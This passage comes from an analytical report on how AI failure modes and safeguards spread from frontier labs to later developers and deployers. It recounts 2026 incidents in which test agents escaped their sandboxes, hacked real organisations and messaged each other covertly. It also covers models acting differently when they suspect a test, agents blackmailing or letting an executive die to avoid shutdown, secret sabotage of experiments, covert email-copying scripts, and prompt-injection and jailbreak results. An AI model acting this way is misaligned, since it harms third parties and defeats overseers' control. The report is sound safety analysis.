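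This also shows a bias in the averages. Researchers can measure a lag only once it has ended, so averages of four or five months cover only gaps that open-weight models have already closed. They leave out any capability those models still lack, however long closed models have had it. By December 2026, closed models had moved well beyond Mythos Preview's level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two that, in every run they completed, broke into a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted way in.

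### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Lags are short partly because training gets cheaper, which is the access effect that Heim and Pilz describe. For example, in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Its estimated training computation was under a tenth of GPT-5's, although the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

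A later developer can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. In July 2026 the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak exploit results, which would make sense if the closed models' safeguards kept them from producing many exploits to copy. Distillation can also add to accident risk, because the later developer can acquire a skill quickly without learning what the first holder found out about how that skill fails.

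Theft could shorten the lag most, because a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights gets the capability before the public does. Restricted weights can also spread quickly without a break-in, as Meta's Llama did when it leaked after only a week.

Withholding a model lengthens the lag because others can't rent it or train on its outputs. The laboratory has longer to study the model, but outside researchers can't look for faults in it. Developers of open-weight models sometimes delay publishing the weights too. RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been growing, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones, as @IT reported. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1.

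### What a few months allow

The rates of improvement assumed in the previous section can be used to estimate how much a lag of 4 to 7 months lowers the hazard for newcomers. If the hazard halves every four months, an actor that joins four months after the first holder starts at 50% of the original hazard, and one that joins after seven months starts at 30%. With the eight-month halving time from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the figures are 71% and 55%. For newcomers to start at a tenth of the original hazard, the lag would have to be 13 months at the faster rate and almost 27 at the slower one. These figures all assume that newcomers inherit every lesson.

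The time available for learning is also shorter than the lag. Someone has to notice a failure, work out its cause, find a fix and tell other developers. A later developer that wants to train the fix into its model has to receive it before training ends. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 was released, so any lesson from the public's use of Fable 5.1 had to pass through all those stages in less than 64 days.

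Some of this work can be quick. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out. But they measured its capabilities, which is easier than discovering how it goes wrong. A fault that millions of users run into every day might be found and fixed well within four months, while a rare one may not appear at all. In the earlier hypothetical example, with three first holders and a doubling every six months, all the holders accumulate about 1.3 holder-years in the first four months. A failure that happens once in ten holder-years would have about a 12% chance of occurring in that time.

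Fixes that depend on other institutions may take even longer. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That comparison concerns misuse, but after an accident a hospital would still have to change its software, procedures and staff training. A few months may be too short for that, even when the AI developer already knows what went wrong.

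## How failure modes become known

A failure at one laboratory protects another only if people notice it, disclose it, diagnose it and find a fix. The delays at each step add up, and the steps' probabilities of success multiply together. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only 41% of failures would end in a fix that anyone else could use.

The diffusion-lag argument assumes that failure modes become known while later actors are still waiting for the capability, but it doesn't specify how. If knowledge comes with time, a long enough lag is sufficient. If it comes from use, laboratories may learn little while only a few of them hold the capability, and later holders' own accidents may reveal the danger. Economists have modelled both possibilities.

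### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to do harm in the sectors that use it. They mostly have misuse in mind, but their equations apply equally whether or not anyone intends the harm.

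Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that society gives to one. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance λ per year of arriving, so every quiet year makes society a little more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so μ takes about 16 quiet years to fall to 10%.

The key assumption in this equation is that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has fully rolled out. They also say that in practice early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk.

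A sector should switch to the new technology once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck)

Here η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back after a disaster, and the loss from being stuck covers all later damage and forgone output. If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero and there would be no reason in this model to delay adoption.

The best path is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extending to the others as μ falls. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. If the old technology improves at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would do more damage in a disaster.

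This resembles the diffusion-lag argument, since the last sectors to adopt do so when the danger looks small. But it describes what a planner should do. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and if the most harmful uses do the least damage to their adopters, the most dangerous sectors may adopt first.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects the assumption that time alone teaches. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Li Gan, whose hazard model appears earlier.) His model has two periods. Let x be the level of adoption in the first, from 0 for none to 1 for full adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance that regulators see a sign of the harm is also x. After a first period with no such sign, they should believe that AI is harmful with probability

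μ̃ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

In Gans's model, how much is learned about AI's safety depends on the level of adoption, x. If nobody adopts, x is zero and the updated belief μ̃ equals the prior belief μ, so nothing is learned by waiting. One period without an accident is enough to prove that AI is safe if everybody adopts. Gans represents the rival assumption, "lab learning", by replacing x with a constant, so that learning no longer depends on adoption.

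Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight the planner gives to the second period. Adopting fully at once is worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected gain or loss in the first period, and the third is the value of carrying on if AI proves harmless. Take b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 33%. One who counted the value of learning would adopt at anything up to about 49%. (The general threshold in Gans's draft has a minus sign where this condition requires a plus, and would wrongly give 90%.)

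If the planner cannot reverse what it adopts in the first period, then with the same numbers and a 35% probability of harm, its best choice is to adopt about 46% of the way. This lets it learn something while limiting how much it cannot undo. The best choice would be full adoption if adoption were reversible, and no adoption if there were no prospect of learning.

### When the accident is irreversible

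In both papers, "irreversible" adoption means that users cannot go back to the old technology. An irreversible accident is one whose harm remains even if everybody stops using the technology the next day, and the two models differ in how they treat such harm.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can learn about a disaster without suffering it, because the timing of the discovery doesn't depend on whether any sector has adopted the technology. This assumption fits a danger that researchers could discover in a laboratory, but not an accident that people discover only when it happens, since somebody has to be running the system for it to happen. If the accident would be permanent and enormous, the best policy in the model is to wait until μ, the probability of a disaster, is close to zero, and the only loss from waiting is forgone output.

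In Gans's model, learning from use has limited value when the damage is huge. If the damage is a million times the benefit, a planner who ignores learning accepts a probability of harm of up to one in a million, and taking learning into account raises that to just under two in a million. Learning can at most double the acceptable risk, because the planner has to run the whole risk to get the information. A longer future in which to enjoy the benefits would raise that limit.

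People can safely learn about catastrophic accidents from using AI only if smaller failures with the same causes come first. In 2026, several laboratories had failures that might be of this smaller kind.

### The test breakouts of 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models taking a hacking test in a closed environment had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had also broken into real organisations during tests. These were accidents in the sense used here, because the developers had meant the models to attack only test targets.

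| Whose models | When the break-ins happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Before late July | By late July | By 6 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's news, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It went through 141,006 test runs and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. Anthropic had not noticed any of them before, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*.

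Google found out about its incidents less directly. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had run the tests in which both Anthropic's and Google's models escaped. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the other affected laboratories in late July. *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report from Antena 3 that relays the Guardian, adds that Irregular went to Google after learning of the Hugging Face break-in. Google therefore probably learned of its own incidents because OpenAI had published.

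Google published nothing about Gemini hacking three companies during a cybersecurity test until the Wall Street Journal had the story. It saw no need to, because the model had done the companies no damage. Another reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), was that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

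There is less evidence about Meta. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a BBC report of Meta's disclosure dated 6 August. ETV Bharat links Meta's case to Irregular as well, so the same warning may have reached Meta, but the order of the dates doesn't prove that. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

Constantin (2026) reported on 5 August, in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, that OpenAI and the UK's AISI had disclosed further escapes on a single day. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident of its own.

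This sequence doesn't fit either economic model well. Anthropic had the evidence in its files from April but didn't notice it for three months, despite tens of thousands of further test runs. Once Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, a deliberate search found it in two days. A single disclosure can therefore greatly help other laboratories that already hold the relevant records.

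The breakouts also make it harder to separate lab learning from learning by doing. All of these failures occurred in tests before any customer was involved, which is where a cautious planner would want them, but real organisations still suffered the break-ins.

Anthropic gave its public account between three and four months after its first incident, which was slow compared with the lag in hacking ability that AISI put at 4 to 7 months. A developer four months behind would have had at most a month to find out what had gone wrong and change its own practice.

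Sabin reports that the same problems at Irregular lay behind the incidents at several laboratories. This is a small example of a shared flaw causing accidents at many organisations. Sharing a supplier helped afterwards, since Irregular could warn its clients first, in private, and correct its own set-up for all of them. A start-up or foreign laboratory with no connection to Irregular had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

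### Seeing a failure without understanding it

OpenAI noticed early that its agents were reaching the internet without permission. They first did so on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and one of the company's teams saw instances before the end of the month. The same team saw agents that were supposed to work separately leaving each other messages on an internal service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

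Nobody at OpenAI grasped how serious its accidental attack was until eight weeks after the first unauthorised access. OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face partly by chance. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Victims can't be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face did, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected nothing.

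OpenAI's first fix failed because it was based on a poor diagnosis. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they had been using. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate vulnerabilities and continuing to test. The patches blocked particular routes but left the agents just as inclined to look for new ones.

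OpenAI later investigated where that inclination came from. Some tasks in the test may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face incident, 93% were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. Training had made this worse. In some earlier exercises, agents had earned rewards after getting round obstacles in ways their developers never intended, and OpenAI thinks this may have taught them to do it again.

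Outsiders could check only part of this account. OpenAI commissioned a review from two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, dates the earliest relevant behaviour to 8 May, so the review did not cover the weeks in which the behaviour developed.

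The experts also disagree about what kind of failure this was, and the answer affects how much late adopters can gain from it. Woodward and Rogoyski see a failure of containment, in which the models followed their instructions and the operators failed to enforce any boundaries. They point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model, so if they are right, the lesson is inexpensive and easy for others to adopt. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own incidents, in which its models were told they had no internet access when they did. OpenAI concluded that its case was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If so, part of the remedy lies in how developers train models, which is harder for late adopters to copy.

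The records partly support OpenAI's view. One of its agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four of its runs and never stopped for that reason. A newer Anthropic model did stop, although Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Better containment would have prevented the harm in every case, but it is of limited help to a business whose AI agent needs the internet to do its job. Such a business has to rely on the model's own behaviour.

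After the incident, OpenAI promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it. This addresses the June failure quite directly, but it protects other laboratories only if they do something similar. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a research company's agents attacked a real website during an experiment in October, and the incident became public on 16 November. By then, the danger of agents leaving their test environments had been in the news for three months.

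### Prompt injection

Some failures, such as prompt injection, are widely known and reasonably well understood but still have no full fix. An AI model reading a web page or an email may follow instructions hidden in the text as though they came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. An attacker usually plants the instructions, so the problem is partly one of misuse, but the organisation running the model doesn't intend the harm.

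Anyone can demonstrate prompt injection, and researchers have discussed it openly from the start, so finding and publicizing the failure went well. It is hard to fix because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, limit what an agent can do, and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out, which was still generally true in late 2026.

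Trying to fix one failure can also cause another. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

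More than four years passed between the naming of prompt injection and that disclosure, at least seven times AISI's longest estimate of the open-weight lag in hacking. An organisation that adopts AI agents late will know about the problem from its first day but will still be exposed to it.

### Failures that ordinary use does not reveal

The chain works best for failures that many users meet in everyday work, which developers may find and fix within a few months. Other failures need unusual conditions. OpenAI's agents went wrong in large numbers, after very long efforts on tasks that may have been impossible. A test of one agent on a solvable task would not have exposed the problem. Ordinary use would have been little better at exposing it, because OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings and instructions it uses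 for ChatGPT, as CyberScoop reports. This protects ChatGPT's users, but it also means that their use could produce fewer than a hundredth as many warnings. A later holder who runs a similar model without those settings would face the failure at its full rate.

Some effects appear only after a technology is in wide use. Gans notes that laboratory studies can detect the direct effects of AI but not those that arise as people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term but have broader effects once millions of people use it. The first few adopters cannot warn later ones about failures of this kind, because the failures don't occur until there are many adopters.

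The argument is weakest for failures that a system conceals. Both economic models treat an uneventful period as good news, which makes sense only if a dangerous system would probably have shown some sign of danger. Gans's formula can be extended to cover this. Let q be the chance that full adoption of a harmful system reveals the harm, so that the chance of a warning is qx instead of x:

μ̃ = μ(1 − qx) / [μ(1 − qx) + 1 − μ]

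Suppose μ, the probability that the system is dangerous, starts at 20% and everybody adopts. If use always reveals the harm, a period without reported harm brings μ down to zero. If use reveals it one time in ten, μ falls only to about 18%. If use never reveals it, μ stays at 20% no matter how many people use the system or how long they wait. People who assumed use always reveals the harm (q = 1) would still conclude that the system was safe.

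The investigations of 2026 depended heavily on the agents not hiding what they were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their models' motives because the models had written out their reasoning as they worked. Even so, OpenAI had to improve its automated monitors using hindsight before it could measure how often the behaviour had occurred in training. If a system had kept its aims out of its written reasoning, investigators would have had only its actions as evidence.

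Anthropic's incidents also suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes it is in a test. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. The newer model stopped after deciding that its target was real. In these cases the models behaved worse when they believed nothing was real, so testing exposed the problem. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would be much more dangerous, because it would pass its evaluations and later holders would receive it with a clean record and the hazard still present.

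## Whether later developers and deployers take up known safeguards

Once a fix is known, who has to install it, and who pays, depends on where the safeguard sits.

### Where safeguards sit

| Where it sits | Examples | Who pays | Who updates it | Does a later actor get it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | Training it to refuse dangerous requests or ignore planted instructions; leaving hazardous material out of its training data | The developer | The developer, by releasing a new version | Deployers do. Later developers have to train their own |
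| In the provider's service | Programs that screen requests and replies; monitoring; cutting off customers | The provider | The provider, at any time | Renters do. Downloaders don't |
| In the deployer's set-up | Limits on what an agent may touch; isolation from other systems; backups; standing instructions | The deployer | The deployer | No |

Organisations that rent access to a hosted model get all the provider's past corrections from their first day, but an organisation that downloads a model gets only the safeguards the developer trained into it. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that downloads a model has to manage access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement itself, and test its own system for weaknesses by attacking it.

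Organisations that download a model can add some of the protection it lacks. The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But each organisation has to find such a tool, install it and keep it up to date.

Deployers have to put some safeguards in place themselves, whether they rent a model or download one. For example, a provider can make its model less likely to delete a customer's records by mistake, but the customer decides whether to keep backups.

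### A known failure in newer models

The most direct evidence on accidents concerns a failure researchers described in 2025. In a simulated company, AI agents that learned they were about to be shut down often blackmailed the executive responsible without being asked to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

*From 8B to Frontier* describes a repeat of this test on 22 models from nine developers, usually with 100 runs per condition. The experimenters also tested some of the models in two other scenarios, one where the agent could leak confidential documents and one where it could cancel an emergency call and leave the executive to die.

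| Model | Blackmail | Leaking | Leaving the executive to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have largely stopped their own models from blackmailing. But four models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, blackmailed in 72%, 94%, 95% and 99% of runs, and the newer ones were generally worse. Arriving late can't be the whole explanation, because Google is a leading laboratory and its Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly.

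The low scores may make the models look better behaved than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, which may have improved its behaviour.

Later developers don't look clearly worse on a newer failure, in which models sabotage work they object to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot, did so in one. The other ten models never did. Many models interfered without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs, Kimi K2.6 in ten, DeepSeek V4 in eight and GPT-5.5 in seven.

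Together, the two studies suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the blackmail test because they had worked on that particular problem, not because their models are safer in every respect. That would fit the diffusion-lag argument quite well, since it would mean that developers can fix a failure once they know about it and that a later developer has to do the work itself. The evidence is thin, though. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on 20 runs, and they refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which probably makes those two look worse than the rest.

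### What deployers can do with an instruction

*From 8B to Frontier* also tests one of the easiest safeguards for a deployer to add, a standing instruction not to jeopardise human safety. Its effect varied widely between models. The blackmail rate fell from 95% to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 91% to 9% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, but only from 99% to 85% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the oldest DeepSeek model didn't improve at all.

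The effect can also vary between tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instruction cut the rate of leaving the executive to die from 91% to between 10% and 13%, but it cut the blackmail rate only from 99% to 64%. A deployer who had tested the instruction only on the first scenario would have overestimated its effect on the second.

Deployers can also increase leaking by accident. Telling V4 Pro that all strategies were acceptable raised its leaking rate from 54% to 100%, and a business might well write something similar to encourage an agent to be resourceful.

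### Resistance to hijacking

Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent. For the organisation running the agent, it counts as an accident.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar comparison, set in a simulated office where agents handled invented emails, calendars and documents. The testers chose from 31 publicly available attacks, using whichever worked best against the model for each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

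CAISI then tested one malicious task in one hiding place, using an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

This is roughly what one would expect if Z.ai had learned from published attacks but had done less than the leaders to prepare for new ones. CAISI had noticed in earlier work that systems that resisted known attacks still fell to others. The first result is encouraging on diffusion lag, because it concerns the kind of failure that a later developer could have read about. But it covers only one developer, and the other open-weight models in the comparison, also from Chinese companies, did worse.

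Part of the gap may come from the providers' safeguards rather than from training. CAISI tested the closed US models as the public gets them, with the providers' additional protections on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any extra protection. The comparison fairly reflects what a newcomer gets by renting a closed model or downloading GLM-5.2, but it can't separate the effects of each developer's training from those of the added safeguards.

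### Results that concern misuse

Most other comparisons test whether a model will help somebody who wants to do harm. They are relevant to accidents mainly as a sign of how much work a developer puts into safeguards.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and dangerous uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Yet GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in its abilities in these areas.

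CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's rules). But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks over as many as 300 turns, with no malicious purpose stated. Z.ai had therefore built a safeguard, but it depended heavily on how the user described the work. This kind of safeguard does little to prevent accidents, because people who give an agent routine work have no malicious purpose to declare.

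DeepSeek's models did much worse in 2025. With public jailbreaks, they complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of CAISI's tests, compared with 5% to 12% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GLM-5.2's better results a year later are consistent with later developers adopting defenses against known jailbreaks, but could just as easily reflect a difference between the two companies.

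Leading and following companies also overlap in their safety benchmark scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists average scores of 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.91 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.87 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4. Nearly all the difference comes from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, on which GPT-5 scored 0.98, DeepSeek R1 0.47 and Grok-4 0.40. Every model scored at least 0.92 on the other four tests.

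*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the security firm Superagent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed all three open-weight models. Nemotron comes from the American chipmaker Nvidia, so the divide is not simply between American and Chinese companies.

### Followers that added safeguards

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework, which sets out how a developer tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. In August it decided to hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai intended to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and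 security controls.

Two weeks is short, but a delay before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach, in which how openly a model is released would depend on how safe the developer has shown it to be.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing hacking-related material from the training data and the trial-and-error training exercises but keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

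Moonshot was worried about misuse, but its filtering could also make some accidents less likely. The agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 did so by hacking, and a less skilled agent would have found fewer ways out. Filtering is probably also harder to undo than a trained refusal once a model has been downloaded, because anyone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model.

Still, K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability and outscored its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, a limit that rises whenever a closed laboratory releases a stronger model. Regulation may also have played a part, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

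### Why competition might discourage safeguards

The standard theoretical reason to expect developers to neglect safeguards is that safety takes time and a rival may finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety makes it slower. Only the team with the highest score builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

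A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in ability matter more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, which makes the expected gain εse/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now faces slightly more risk when it does. The gain and the cost balance when

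s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. If everybody's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by trying to overtake it. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

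| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More information and more teams each make the race more dangerous here. Less enmity reduces the risk. With two fully informed teams, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers it from 42% to 23%.

Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

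### Whether the race model fits followers

In the model, developers race to be first and the losers get nothing. A follower that copies an existing capability has already lost, so under the model it has no reason to cut corners on safety. But followers also compete with each other for customers and to be the best open-weight developer, and the same trade-off between speed and safety could apply there.

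The model would then understate the danger, because the losers of a commercial race still release their products. In the example with five teams that know nothing about each other, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, so the winner causes a disaster with probability 60%. If all five released systems at this safety level, and their accidents were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99%.

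On the other hand, a follower can copy safety methods that the leader had to invent, which the model leaves out. If copying a safeguard takes little time, skipping it gains little speed, which has the same effect as a larger μ. Raising μ from 2 to 5 would be enough for the five uninformed teams to take full precautions. The behaviour of Z.ai and Moonshot fits this reasoning, since a two-week delay is a small setback and most customers who want a general programming assistant won't miss the ability to write attacks.

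Distillation is also a danger because followers can use it to copy a capability without the safety work behind it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

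AI companies publish test scores and prices, so followers know a lot about their rivals. This resembles the model's public-information case, which is usually riskier than ignorance. In the model, the added risk comes from knowing who is ahead and by how much. Publishing how a system fails, or how to prevent it, doesn't have this effect, so the result is not a reason to withhold safety research.

Public knowledge can help if the lead is wide. When e is 1, a leader with a known lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, but a leader with a known lead of 1 or more takes full precautions.

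### Who arrives late

Besides competition's effect on how a given developer behaves, selection changes which developers and deployers there are. This could make latecomers either less or more careful than those who had the technology first.

Late developers may have less to spend on safety. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, which isn't much for a company training models near the frontier. But investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could presumably have raised money for safety work despite its low revenue.

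The effect of a small budget is easier to trace for deployers. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, less than any frontier model, according to *From 8B to Frontier*. The same model blackmailed in 95% of runs by default and in 10% with a safety instruction. An organisation that chooses it to save money needs to be unusually good at setting up its own safeguards, but may have no one assigned to do so.

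Evidence also suggests that some organisations deploy late because they are careful. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that many organisations cite the lack of reliable security standards as a reason to delay or abandon AI agents. It considers the problem worst in US government agencies, which it describes as risk-averse. CAISI has also found that security concerns are holding back the use of agents in government.

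These are the reasons organisations give for waiting, and they might not be the real ones. Caution before adoption also does not guarantee competence afterwards. An agency that waited for good security standards would start with safeguards to follow, but one that gave up waiting under pressure to modernise would have gained much less from the delay.

Even a large cautious group may not bring the average hazard down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful latecomers have a tenth of the first holder's hazard and careless ones have three times the first holder's hazard. The average latecomer is then safer than the first holder only if fewer than about 31% of latecomers are careless. If cautious organisations abandon their plans, as some in the think tank's account did, the careless make up a larger share of those who remain.

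## Whether defences spread before the capability does

A careless latecomer can skip every safeguard of its own, but it cannot remove other people's defences. The spread of defences through the rest of society, premise 4 of the diffusion-lag argument, is therefore especially valuable against actors who never improve, since a few of them can account for most of the total risk. If better defences stopped half of all malfunctions from becoming catastrophes, such an actor's contribution to the risk would halve even if it did nothing to become safer.

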